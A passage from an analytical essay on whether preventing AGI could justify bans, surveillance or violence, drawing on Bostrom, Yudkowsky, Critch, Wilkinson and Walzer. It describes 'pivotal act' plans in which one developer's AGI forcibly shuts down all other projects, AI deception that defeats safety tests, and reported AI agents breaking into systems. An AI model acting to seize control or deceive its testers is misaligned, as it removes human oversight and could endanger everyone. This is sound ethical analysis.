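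A second reply to Matthew Barnett is that a ban could be temporary. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a pause that lasts only until governments have set up a regulator, with limits on chip exports to countries that will not cooperate. A short pause would avoid most of the problem in the table. Even if the computation needed to train a given system fell tenfold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 32 over 18 months. A system that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start of the pause would still need thousands of chips running for weeks at the end.

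Even short agreements get harder to keep, however. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers. As their computing power grows, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which gives the other less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can hold for 18.9 months. Shared safety research that each side can verify extends this to 25.5 months, and cheaper monitoring to 31.8. Because the limit comes from growth in computing power, a treaty that restricted new chips should help cooperation last longer.

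A temporary ban also has to end, and Matthew Barnett's German example is a fair warning that it might not. MIRI's treaty has no end date, so its supporters cannot answer the surveillance objection by calling the treaty temporary.

### What nuclear weapons do and do not show

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Bostrom counted nine in 2019, and no terrorist group is believed to have ever had a nuclear weapon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is part of the reason, along with export controls, American protection of allies and the difficulty of making a bomb. None of this involved a world government or extra surveillance of most people.

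How far the nuclear precedent applies to AGI depends first on detection. Enrichment plants and reactors are large and leave radioactive traces, and seismographs pick up bomb tests. Large data centres are also easy to spot, because they use so much electricity. But a bomb needs kilograms of special material, however clever its designer. In 1979 an American magazine published an article on how hydrogen bombs work, despite a legal challenge from the government, and its readers still couldn't make one. By contrast, a published algorithm that halves the compute needed for AGI makes AGI easier to build. Software can also be copied onto a portable drive, unlike plutonium.

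Civilian use also makes AI harder to control. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%, so inspectors can measure the difference. An AI chip can switch from answering patients' questions to training a forbidden model without any visible change. Peter Barnett writes that methods for telling the two uses apart from outside are still at an early stage, and that as a last resort states might have to switch their chips off and let rivals check. The line between civilian and military use was imperfect even for nuclear technology. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

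The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has not kept every country from building a bomb, which is worrying for anyone who needs an AGI ban to work perfectly. North Korea joined the treaty, worked secretly on a bomb, left in 2003 and tested one in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The world has survived these failures because a new nuclear power does not automatically start a war. If one misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, a ban with the same record would only delay that outcome.

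The treaty also required less of the great powers, which kept their own weapons. A ban on AGI would bind them too, as disarmament would, and Bostrom notes that the superpowers achieved only limited reductions in decades of trying. But a weapon that nobody has built yet should be easier to give up. The United States and the Soviet Union also let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. This suggests that rivals can accept very intrusive checks on a few places, but it doesn't show that they could monitor every home.

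### Permanent tyranny as a catastrophe of its own

Some critics fear that a ban would prevent extinction but leave humanity under a dictatorship that never ends. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers this outcome because it includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. He warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

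Past tyrannies did end. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union lost the support of its own people and officials. A worldwide regime would have no foreign enemies, and if machines did its policing, it would have fewer officers who could change sides. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling each year has less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years. If automated surveillance cut the yearly chance to 0.01%, the dictatorship would have a 95% chance of lasting that long.

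Matthew Barnett also worries about damage that would outlast a pause. He cites East Germany, where people were still more likely to vote for socialist politicians decades after the Berlin Wall fell. This is evidence that regimes have lasting effects on political culture, but a difference in how people vote in free elections is rather mild evidence for "irreparable harm".

The test used for war also works here. With *Δp* again the drop in extinction risk, let *t* be the added risk of permanent tyranny and *v* how bad that tyranny would be if extinction counts as 1. Leaving other costs aside, the ban is worth having when

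*Δp > t × v*.

Suppose a ban lowers the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points, and tyranny is 0.75 times as bad as extinction (*v* = 0.75). If enforcement requires universal surveillance and raises the risk of tyranny by 8 points, the ban does more harm than good, because the added risk is as bad as 6 points of extinction risk (8 × 0.75). The ban is clearly worth it if enforcement requires a register of chips and adds only half a point. These numbers are invented, and people will disagree most about *v*. Someone who expects life under the regime to be worse than no life at all would set it above 1.

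The value of *t* should account for the tyranny a ban might prevent as well as any it might cause, so it could even be negative. Without a ban, a government that controlled an obedient superintelligence could watch its citizens more closely than any officer with a screen could, and might conquer its rivals too.

Bostrom also argues that building a careful system in calm times might keep frightened governments from building a crude one in a crisis. This is a better argument for early controls on chips than for early construction of his surveillance network, because a dictator who seized the network could listen to every conversation in the world, whereas a register of AI chips would only show him where the computers were.

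## Can high enough stakes justify any act?

The tests for war and for surveillance weighed the harm of enforcing a ban against the extinction risk it would remove. Step 4 holds that *any* act that lowers the chance of extinction is justified, regardless of the harm it does. Hardly anyone defends it in those words, but a widely taught theory of rational choice implies something close to it, and people who reject step 4 disagree about how far to follow that theory.

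### How a tiny chance can outweigh a murder

Under expected value theory, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and prefers the option with the highest total. Suppose that murdering one innocent person would lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion. With 8.2 billion people alive, the murder saves 8.2 expected lives and takes one, so it has the higher total, even though the victim would die for nothing in all but one case in a billion.

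If only people alive today count, a murder saves more lives on average than it takes only if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than one in 8.2 billion. Counting future people lowers that threshold, as it did in Häggström's example of destroying Germany. If survival would allow another 10¹⁶ people to live, the threshold falls to about one in 10¹⁶.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it as the view that, for any probability *ε* above zero, however tiny, and any finite value *v*, some finite value *V* is large enough that a chance *ε* of getting *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting *v* for certain. In expected value theory, any *V* above *v/ε* is large enough.

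His main example is a choice between two charities. Giving $2,000 to one is certain to save a person from malaria. The other does speculative physics research with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Expected value theory favours the research even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

Fanaticism is still weaker than step 4. A fanatic believes that for every probability there is *some* prize big enough to justify the gamble. Step 4 requires a single prize, human survival, to be big enough for *every* probability, which follows only if survival is infinitely valuable. Even then, an act that might prevent extinction might also cause it, so a fanatic would have to choose whatever lowers the overall risk most. An attack on a laboratory would have to lower it more than any peaceful use of the same effort, including campaigning for a treaty.

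The prevention argument does not depend on fanaticism. A 5% chance of extinction is not tiny, and people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. One person's letter to a politician may have only a tiny chance of changing anything, but it costs little and wrongs nobody.

### Wilkinson's defence and his critics

Most people who accept fanatical conclusions do so because they accept expected value theory. Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism has unpleasant results even for people who don't accept that theory.

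A 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives seems better than saving one life for certain. It also seems better to swap that gamble for one that could save vastly more lives, with a chance of success lower by a millionth of its current value. After about 14 million such swaps, the chance of saving anybody is below one in a million. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last must be better than the certain rescue. To avoid this conclusion, one must hold that at some point no increase in the number of lives saved, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in probability. Wilkinson concedes that some readers will find this easy to accept.

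He next argues that if one gamble is better than another, multiplying every prize by 1,000 shouldn't reverse the ranking, because each additional life is worth as much as the last. Putting a ceiling on value, a common way to avoid fanaticism, breaks this rule. Suppose someone values saving *x* lives at *x/(x + 1,000)*, which never reaches 1. They would prefer a 50% chance of saving 30 people to saving 10 for certain (0.015 against 0.010), but they would prefer saving 10,000 for certain to a 50% chance of saving 30,000 (0.91 against 0.48).

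The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring every probability below some cutoff, which would let us keep the rule about scale. But a trivial benefit with a chance just above the cutoff would then outweigh an enormous one with a chance just below it.

Wilkinson thinks his strongest arguments concern events nobody can change. If value has a ceiling, whether to gamble with lives today may depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, because a happier past leaves the world's total closer to the ceiling. Without a ceiling, uncertainty about the past creates a stranger problem. He assumes only that one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of total value, and a better chance for some levels.

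Suppose we are so unsure how much good and bad there was in the ancient Indus Valley that adding one life barely changes the chance of the world's total reaching any given level. A long shot at an enormous prize can then raise that chance by more, at every level, so it is better than the certain rescue. But if archaeologists settled the facts, someone who rejects fanaticism would judge the long shot no better, whatever those facts were. That person would have to judge the long shot better now, while knowing that learning the facts would change their mind.

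These arguments make it hard to dismiss fanaticism as a simple mistake. Wilkinson also gives evidence against trusting our intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million.

But fanaticism also leaves people open to manipulation. In a 2009 article, Bostrom imagined an unarmed mugger who asks for a man's wallet and promises him a reward tomorrow. However little the man trusts him, the mugger can name a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. A recruiter could make political violence look worthwhile in the same way, by describing a large enough future. Bottomley and Williamson responded to Wilkinson's article in *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024), also published in *Ethics*. The reversal that Wilkinson finds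 absurd may be reasonable in some cases, because someone can gamble with a few lives and still refuse to gamble with a whole city.

The philosopher Bradley Monton objects to betting on long shots because a person lives only once and so has too few chances for one to succeed. Wilkinson replies that if the world's countless decision-makers all maximise expected value, some of their long shots will succeed. This reply works for many small, separate bets, such as donations to research. But humanity can go extinct only once, so nobody can average the results over many tries, and one person's drastic act can ruin everyone else's chance of success.

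Even if Wilkinson is right, step 4 does not follow, because his conclusion is about which prospect is *better*. Someone can agree that the world would have better prospects if an innocent engineer died and still deny that anyone may kill him.

### Prohibitions with and without a threshold

The strictest deontologists believe certain acts are wrong whatever their results. Kant thought it wrong to lie even to prevent a murder, and Catholic moral theology has traditionally forbidden intentionally killing an innocent person, whatever the stakes.

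An absolute prohibition on killing the innocent makes step 4 false and rules out murdering AI researchers, but it does not rule out everything under step 5. Many absolutists allow a state to destroy a military target when it foresees some civilian deaths, provided that it does not intend them and the harm is not disproportionate. They could defend an airstrike on a data centre, even one with guards inside. Universal surveillance does not kill anyone, so they would need a different principle to forbid it.

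Critics of absolutism usually describe a case in which killing one innocent person is certain to save everyone else. If that person isn't killed, all 8.2 billion people die, including them, so refusing to kill protects nobody. Absolutists also have trouble with risk. They can't forbid every act that might kill an innocent person, since that would forbid driving, so they have to decide how large a chance is too large.

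Many deontologists therefore accept what Rawling, in *Deontology*, calls threshold constraints, which forbid certain kinds of act only until enough is at stake. Tyler Cook, who calls this position "moderate deontology", cites Larry Alexander and Anthony Ellis among its critics. A common objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. If a person may kill one to save 1,000 but not to save 999, then one more potential victim makes the killing permissible.

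That complaint doesn't defeat the view, because many sensible rules have vague boundaries. For example, nobody can say exactly how many minutes late is rude. A more serious difficulty for the AGI debate is deciding what to compare with the threshold. The death of 8.2 billion people is surely above it. If the size of the possible harm were enough by itself, the prohibition would lapse for any act with any chance of preventing that harm, and threshold deontology would permit everything that step 4 permits.

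It is more reasonable to count only what the act itself can be expected to achieve. Suppose the threshold is a million lives for each innocent person killed. With 8.2 billion lives at stake, a killing would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than

*1,000,000 / 8,200,000,000*,

or about 0.012 percentage points. That is a million times the smallest cut that made murder pay under expected value theory, but it is still small. If the 10¹⁶ future people count too, the required cut falls to one in 10 billion, and the threshold has almost stopped protecting anyone.

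So a threshold measured in expected lives is a weak defence against fanaticism. Threshold deontologists can strengthen it by also requiring that the act be likely to succeed and that no less harmful act would work. Private violence fails both requirements if, as the evidence suggests, it would not stop AGI and lawful methods remain available. A state's strike on an illegal data centre might meet them if inspectors had confirmed the violation and diplomacy and sanctions had failed.

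### Walzer's supreme emergency

The political philosopher Michael Walzer applied a similar idea to war in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Armies may not deliberately attack civilians, but Walzer allows an exception in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Churchill. The danger must be imminent and horrifying, such as the destruction or enslavement of a people, and there must be no other way to avert it. In his view, leaders who use the exception still do wrong and have to bear the guilt.

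Walzer's example is Britain's bombing of German cities. He thinks it was defensible while Britain stood almost alone against the Nazis and had no other way to attack Germany. A British study in 1941 found that of the crews who reported hitting their targets, only about one in three had dropped their bombs within five miles. Once the Soviet Union and the United States joined the war, Britain had other ways to win, and he condemns the bombing from then on. Yet most of the bombs fell in this later period, including those that killed about 25,000 people in Dresden in February 1945. Britain had built a large bomber force for the emergency and kept using it after the emergency ended.

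Extinction by AGI would meet his condition about the kind of danger, since it would be worse than a Nazi victory. Imminence is much more doubtful, because researchers disagree about when AGI will arrive and whether it will be hostile. Requiring imminence could also be a mistake here, because a misaligned AI may look safe until nobody can stop it, unlike a German invasion fleet, which would have been visible in the Channel. But imminence matters partly because it shows that the danger is real and that no time is left for other methods. Anyone who drops the condition needs other proof of both, such as a finding by international inspectors.

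Walzer allows only political communities to claim the exception. In his view, an individual may fight off an attacker but may not kill a bystander to survive. The exception therefore covers neither an individual who uses violence to prevent AGI nor an AI company.

| View | Private killing | Strike by states on an illegal data centre | Universal surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value theory | Permitted if nothing else has better expected results | Same test | Same test |
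| Absolute prohibition on killing innocents | Never | Possible, if any civilian deaths are unintended and proportionate | Not covered |
| Threshold deontology | Only above the threshold, if likely to work and a last resort | Same test | Same test, with a lower threshold |
| Supreme emergency | Never | Needed only if states mean to kill civilians, and then only in an imminent danger | Not covered, though the last-resort test would suit it |

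None of these views supports step 4 as written. Even expected value theory limits which acts the stakes can justify, unless survival is infinitely valuable. Under all of them, step 6 depends on facts that can't be established from the size of the disaster.

### Firm rules for fallible people

A person who accepts one of these exceptions still has to judge whether it applies. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that people should not trust themselves to make that judgment. He thinks humans evolved to believe sincerely that they should seize power for the good of the tribe, and then to use it for themselves, because ancestors who did this had more children. If so, the feeling that a coup or a murder would serve everyone is poor evidence that it would. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". He proposes that, for the good of the tribe, people should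 never commit murder, even when a murder seems to benefit the tribe.

Philosophers ask whether one should push a man in front of a train if that is certain to save five others. Yudkowsky suggests answering that no human can be as certain as the story requires. He admits this is something of a dodge, because we can be forced to make such choices in real life. Every legal system, for example, has to accept imprisoning some innocent people in order to convict the guilty.

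The fraud at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, fits Yudkowsky's description well. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised to give away most of his fortune, partly to reduce the risk of human extinction, but his crimes also made him rich and influential. A jury convicted him in 2023 of stealing billions of dollars from customers. At his trial, his former colleague Caroline Ellison testified that he called himself a utilitarian and didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted into that view. One case can't show how often such reasoning goes wrong.

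Does fallibility matter when the stakes are enormous? If a mistaken killing costs one life and a correct one saves 8.2 billion, even someone who is usually wrong should apparently go ahead. That changes once we allow for drastic acts that *raise* the risk of extinction. Let *c* be the chance that the person's judgement is right, *x* the cut in extinction risk if it is, *y* the increase if it isn't, and *S* the number of lives at stake. Ignoring the direct victims, the act is worthwhile only if

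*c × x × S > (1 − c) × y × S*.

If a mistake would endanger the same billions of people, *S* cancels out. Higher stakes then give no extra reason to act, and the decision depends on how reliable the judgement is. Suppose that one in 10,000 proposals for a killing is a true exception, and that people recognise a true exception 90% of the time but wrongly see one in 1% of the other cases. Someone convinced that they have found an exception then has less than a 1% chance of being right, and *x* would have to be more than 111 times *y* to justify acting. These figures are invented, and the argument is weak if *y* is close to zero. But an attack could easily make safety work or a treaty less likely, so *y* is probably not that small.

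A consequentialist can accept the rule. Rule consequentialists hold that an act is right if it follows the set of rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, defenders believe that this approach will not permit egregious acts such as killing innocent people for a better outcome. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected that keeping a rule when one knows that breaking it would do more good is "rule worship". Yudkowsky's version largely avoids this objection because the person keeping the rule does not know this. He describes his position as consequentialism one level up, which means choosing the way of making decisions that has the best results.

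The drawback is that someone who always keeps the rule will also keep it in the rare case where breaking it would be right. The rule does give utilitarians the limit on justified action that Dossier said they lacked, though this limit depends on human error and would not apply to a being that made none. Yudkowsky accepts this. In 2008 he wrote that an AI could be right to sacrifice one person to save five if its estimates were accurate and it had no tendency to be corrupted by power, and that such a tendency would not appear in an AI by itself. Today's systems learn from vast amounts of human writing and could pick up human faults from it, so his exemption for AI looks less safe.

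### The unilateralist's curse

Corrupt motives aren't necessary for things to go wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can take some step that affects them all. If the step is a bad idea, most of them will see that, but it takes only one who doesn't. As with the audience of ten million, if *N* people each have a probability *p* of wrongly judging the step to be good, the chance that at least one takes it is

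*1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*.

If 100 people each have a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that a drastic act is right, the chance that at least one of them acts is 63%. With 300 people, it is 95%. For the group of 100 to have only a 1% risk, each person's error rate would have to be about one in 10,000.

The formula holds only if people make their mistakes independently. Members of a movement read the same books and talk to one another, so they may make the same mistakes, and the chance that at least one of them acts would then be lower than 63%. But if they did share a mistake, many of them could act on it at once.

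Bostrom and colleagues compare the problem to an auction in which every bidder has to guess what an oil field is worth. The bidder with the highest guess wins, and so has probably paid too much. Sensible bidders therefore bid less. Similarly, someone who finds that all their peers could take a drastic step but have declined should suspect that they have overestimated its value. In one of the article's models, where each person's estimate is as uncertain as the value itself, each member of a group of four should act only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero, while someone acting alone could act on any estimate above zero.

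People can also escape the curse by letting a group or an institution decide, which the article sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting only the tallest person decide would remove the bias toward acting, though a law or a majority vote would be more sensible. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they could discuss the dangers together. The pause held until the following February, when a conference at Asilomar, California, set guidelines for resuming the work.

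One objection is that some people who defied their peers were right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to it presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote that included the public might have favoured the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally, while *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* stresses that the curse isn't inherent in every group of agents, since those who allow for it properly can avoid most of the damage.

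Both criticisms have some merit, but neither helps the case for violence much. Ellsberg gave voters information and left the decision to them, whereas a killing is irreversible and takes the decision away from everyone else.

The curse also supports the prevention argument, because one developer can decide on everyone's behalf to build AGI. If ten developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that their system is safe, the chance that at least one of them releases a dangerous system is 65%. If each developer is left to decide, the most optimistic one therefore decides for everyone. National laws only create the same problem between countries, since the most optimistic country then decides.

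Vetoes create the opposite problem. If five governments must all approve a good treaty and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty fails 41% of the time. This is a reason to prefer majority votes to unanimity where possible, although a majority can hardly bind a nuclear power that disagrees.

### One developer stopping all the others

The curse applies most directly to a plan that AI safety researchers call a "pivotal act". The first developer to build an AGI it trusts would use it to shut down every other AGI project by force, before one of them built something that killed everybody. Under the definitions above, this is private violence even if nobody is hurt, because a company would be destroying other people's property without any state's authority.

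Yudkowsky made the case for a pivotal act in a 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin*. If a careful company builds a safe AGI and then does nothing, a careless rival may build an unsafe one six months later. Using the AGI to improve public debate would not stop the rival. He also argued that no *weak* pivotal act exists, because an AI able to stop every other project would be too powerful for its makers to rely on its limited abilities to keep it safe.

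In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch says he has heard dozens of people argue for such a plan, at least a dozen of them seriously. He accepts that AGI could cause extinction and that a single safe AGI won't protect the world if other projects continue. But he denies that the company must therefore stop those projects itself. He argues that well before it has AGI, the company will probably have other startling abilities to show governments and neutral experts, who can then help regulate the technology.

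He also argues that merely intending a pivotal act does harm. Rivals who learn of the plan will fear for their property and their safety, and will race to build AGI first. The company will have to hire people willing to act against the rest of the world, who will find it hard to trust outsiders or one another. If they get a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before someone can stop them. Critch does think humanity should have an emergency means of shutting down a runaway AI, but he does not want AGI developers to be the ones who build it.

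One commenter answered that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." On this view, people who favour pivotal acts have considered governments and given up on them, because most institutions don't share their fear of extinction. Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposed that several states and companies each build part of a worldwide defence against rogue AI, so that nobody changes the whole world alone. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague, and that someone would still have to monitor every computer and use force against countries that refused.

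Yudkowsky is right that a shared process can be coercive too. But sharing the decision reduces the risk even if the force is the same, because several parties have to make the same mistake before anything irreversible happens. With a pivotal act, one developer's mistake is enough. The first developer to act will tend to be the one most confident in its own AI, and so the one most likely to have overestimated how safe it is. Its mistake could cause the catastrophe it meant to prevent, which makes *y* in the earlier inequality about as large as it can be.

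Events since 2022 give some support to each side. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed that governments are more capable than the pessimists expected. But President Trump still refused to slow down after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, which is close to the kind of demonstration Critch hoped would persuade outsiders. A developer could take his refusal as proof that it must act alone, and its rivals could draw the same conclusion, each trusting its own AI.

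## What would be lost if AGI were delayed or never built?

Even if every country obeyed a ban on AGI, people could die of diseases that AGI might have cured. Step 3, that AGI should be prevented, holds only if this loss is smaller than the danger the ban removes.

About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. Suppose, very generously, that a safe AGI would end these deaths on the day it arrived. A ban that cut the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points would save 410 million expected lives, which is about the number of people who die of ordinary causes in six and a half years. If only deaths count, the ban is worthwhile if it delays AGI by less than six and a half years. A ban that lasted for decades would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

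### Bostrom's heart patient

Nick Bostrom gives the fullest version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He rejects the comparison of AGI to Russian roulette because declining to play would not make humanity safe. He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease who may die during surgery but will soon die without it. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

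He counts only the interests of people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. In his simplest model, these people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, its medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, and they live another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Let *p* be the chance that it goes badly. Building it gives people (1 − *p*) × 1,400 expected years, while never building it gives them 40. So building it raises their life expectancy if

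*p < 1 − 40/1,400*,

or about 97%. In general, the break-even risk is 1 minus the years people expect without AGI divided by the years they expect if it goes well.

The argument would still apply if the gain were far smaller than 1,400 years. If AGI added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it added two years, the break-even risk would be 4.8%, close to the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

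### Counting later years for less

Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately, though someone who cared only about expected years of life would be indifferent. Bostrom therefore adds some features of real preferences to the model.

Many people value a benefit less the longer they have to wait for it. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, the 40 years without AGI are worth about 18 years at full value, and the 1,400 years with it only about 33, because the distant centuries count for almost nothing. The break-even risk then falls to 44%, though it rises again if AGI makes life better as well as longer. Extra years may also matter less to someone who already has plenty. To account for this, Bostrom uses a curve from health economics in which doubling the length of a life makes it about 1.67 times as valuable.

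| Assumptions | Building AGI now beats never building it if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| AGI raises remaining life from 40 to 60 years | 33% |
| AGI raises it from 40 to 1,400 years | 97% |
| 40 to 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| The same, with life twice as good after AGI | 72% |
| The same again, with diminishing value of extra years | 61% |

Bostrom gives the first two figures, and the other three follow from his formulas. Different assumptions can produce almost any answer, but every figure in the table is higher than most experts' estimates of the risk.

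### How long to wait for a safer AGI

The choice is usually how long to delay AGI, rather than whether to build it today or never, because a delay gives researchers time to make it safer. Bostrom assumes the risk falls by a fixed fraction each year and asks when people alive now should stop waiting.

Suppose AGI carries a 20% risk of extinction and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But a person with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that had an 80% chance of going well, which lowers their chance of seeing a good outcome by about 2 points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, and the best wait is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting lowers it by 5 points and the loss is little more than 1 point, so a longer wait makes sense.

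| Risk at the start | Share of the risk removed each year | Best wait if all years count equally | Best wait with a 3% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years |

Slow progress can favour launching AGI at once, because people gain little by waiting and grow old in the meantime. With discounting, it can instead favour a very long wait, such as 76 years. Most people now alive would be dead by then, so for them such a wait is close to never building AGI at all.

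The model's recommended waits in the 10% rows end with a launch while the chance of killing everybody is still between 15% and 19%.

Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% a year for another year, and slowly after that. The best pause is about 16 months whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and it roughly halves the risk. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, in many of his scenarios they would do best to speed up, so that the period of faster safety work starts sooner.

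MIRI's draft treaty would instead stop development well before AGI. Bostrom's plan works only if the AGI does no harm while people study it and they can trust what they find. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that safety tests are informative only if the AI is unable or unwilling to deceive the testers, which is part of what the tests are supposed to establish. Bostrom acknowledges that a 16-month pause would also be hard for a company whose lead over its rivals is a few months. His late pause might therefore need an international agreement too, at a time when breaking it would be most tempting.

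### Are the extra years real?

Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could stop ageing, or how soon its treatments would reach most people. Bostrom's average doesn't show who would receive the extra years. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* imagined that only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years. That would raise average life expectancy by about four hours, and the break-even risk would fall from 97% to about one in 80,000. The case is extreme, since medicines usually get cheaper, but it shows how much the result depends on how widely the treatments are shared. Another commenter noted that the model treats death as the worst outcome, although an AI that obeyed a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude.

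People might also live longer without AGI. Bostrom thinks that if researchers became confident of slowing age-related decline by 90% within five years, people might do well to postpone AGI for 50 years, because most of them could expect to be alive at the end. A critic in the comments observed that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that longevity research has been slow so far and that new treatments might be too expensive to help most of the world. A ban on AGI would not necessarily prevent a breakthrough, since Aguirre's plan and MIRI's both allow narrow medical AI, though MIRI's cap would rule out training very large new models.

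Several commenters brought up cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods already preserve enough for revival, yet hardly anyone signs up, which he blames on social obstacles. Most people may also want a chance at a very long life much less than his model assumes, in which case they would accept far less risk to get it.

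In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want things the paper's model leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Bostrom answered that concern for one's parents favors developing superintelligence sooner, since they have less time to wait. His reply addresses the wish for children's happiness better than the wish for the world to survive, because people may feel very differently about dying at 80 than about dying along with everyone they know, even if their life expectancy is the same.

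### Did anyone ask the patient?

Surgeons ask for consent before they operate, but the heads of AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. Even the taxi driver in a story Häggström tells asks his passengers before jumping a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car.

Häggström concedes that individual consent can't work on this scale, because a veto for every person would forbid any large project, but he thinks the companies still need democratic consent from a well-informed public. In *Full speed ahead!*, his response to Bostrom's paper, he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. When Kulveit raised a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that patients can use an analysis of the risks to decide for themselves, and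 that he was not deciding who should choose for humanity.

A majority vote on when to launch AGI would leave a serious conflict between voters. With a 3% discount, Bostrom's formula gives a break-even risk of about 76% for someone who expects to live 10 more years, but only 34% for someone who expects to live 60. The old and the sick therefore have reason to want an earlier launch than the young do. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would also favour an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and often less time left.

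A dying person could complain that nobody asked for their consent to a ban either. One commenter compared a government that blocks AI medicine to a gunman who stops a surgeon from saving a patient. Another answered that people would be missing out on a benefit, as they would if a scientist retired a year before discovering a cure. The gunman seems the closer comparison, because a ban stops willing developers by force. But if the surgeon's method might also kill everyone else in the hospital, stopping him could be right, even though his patient loses the chance of a cure.

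Someone who accepts one risk of extinction may also end up accepting many. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed calling the highest chance of extinction a person would accept their "Faust parameter", and put his own at 2%. If developers took a separate 2% risk with each new model, the chance of extinction would exceed 50% by the 35th release.

### Future generations

If future people matter as much as those alive now, delay matters far less than extinction. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose a hundred-millionth of that time, while extinction would lose nearly all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then justify a delay of up to ten million years. Bostrom himself made a similar argument in 2003.

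Delay is still risky on this view, because other disasters could destroy humanity while it waits. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) notes that a safe superintelligence could reduce most other dangers, including those from synthetic biology. Delay therefore tends to lower the total risk only if the danger from AI is high compared with all the others. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), humanity should wait as long as a year of safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than other disasters lower the chance of surviving the year.

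Take the earlier example, in which the risk from AI is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and suppose that other disasters have a 0.1% chance per year of ending humanity. The best wait is then about 29 years, by which time the risk from AI is below 1%. For people alive now, it was eight months. The reasoning is the same in both cases, but a person has a 2.5% chance of dying in a given year and humanity has only a 0.1% chance. (The 0.1% is invented. A world full of engineered viruses could be much more dangerous.)

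Most people care about future generations as well as themselves. A commenter rebuilt Bostrom's model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. In this example, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. They could still expect to live about 1,000 years. A modest concern for the future is therefore enough to overturn the case for hurrying, at least if safety work progresses steadily during the delay.

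Binder found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept higher risks. A new safety technique may therefore leave humanity less safe than if it had stayed secret. If the technique halves the risk, a selfish developer may launch at once instead of waiting for further progress.

### What never building AGI might cost

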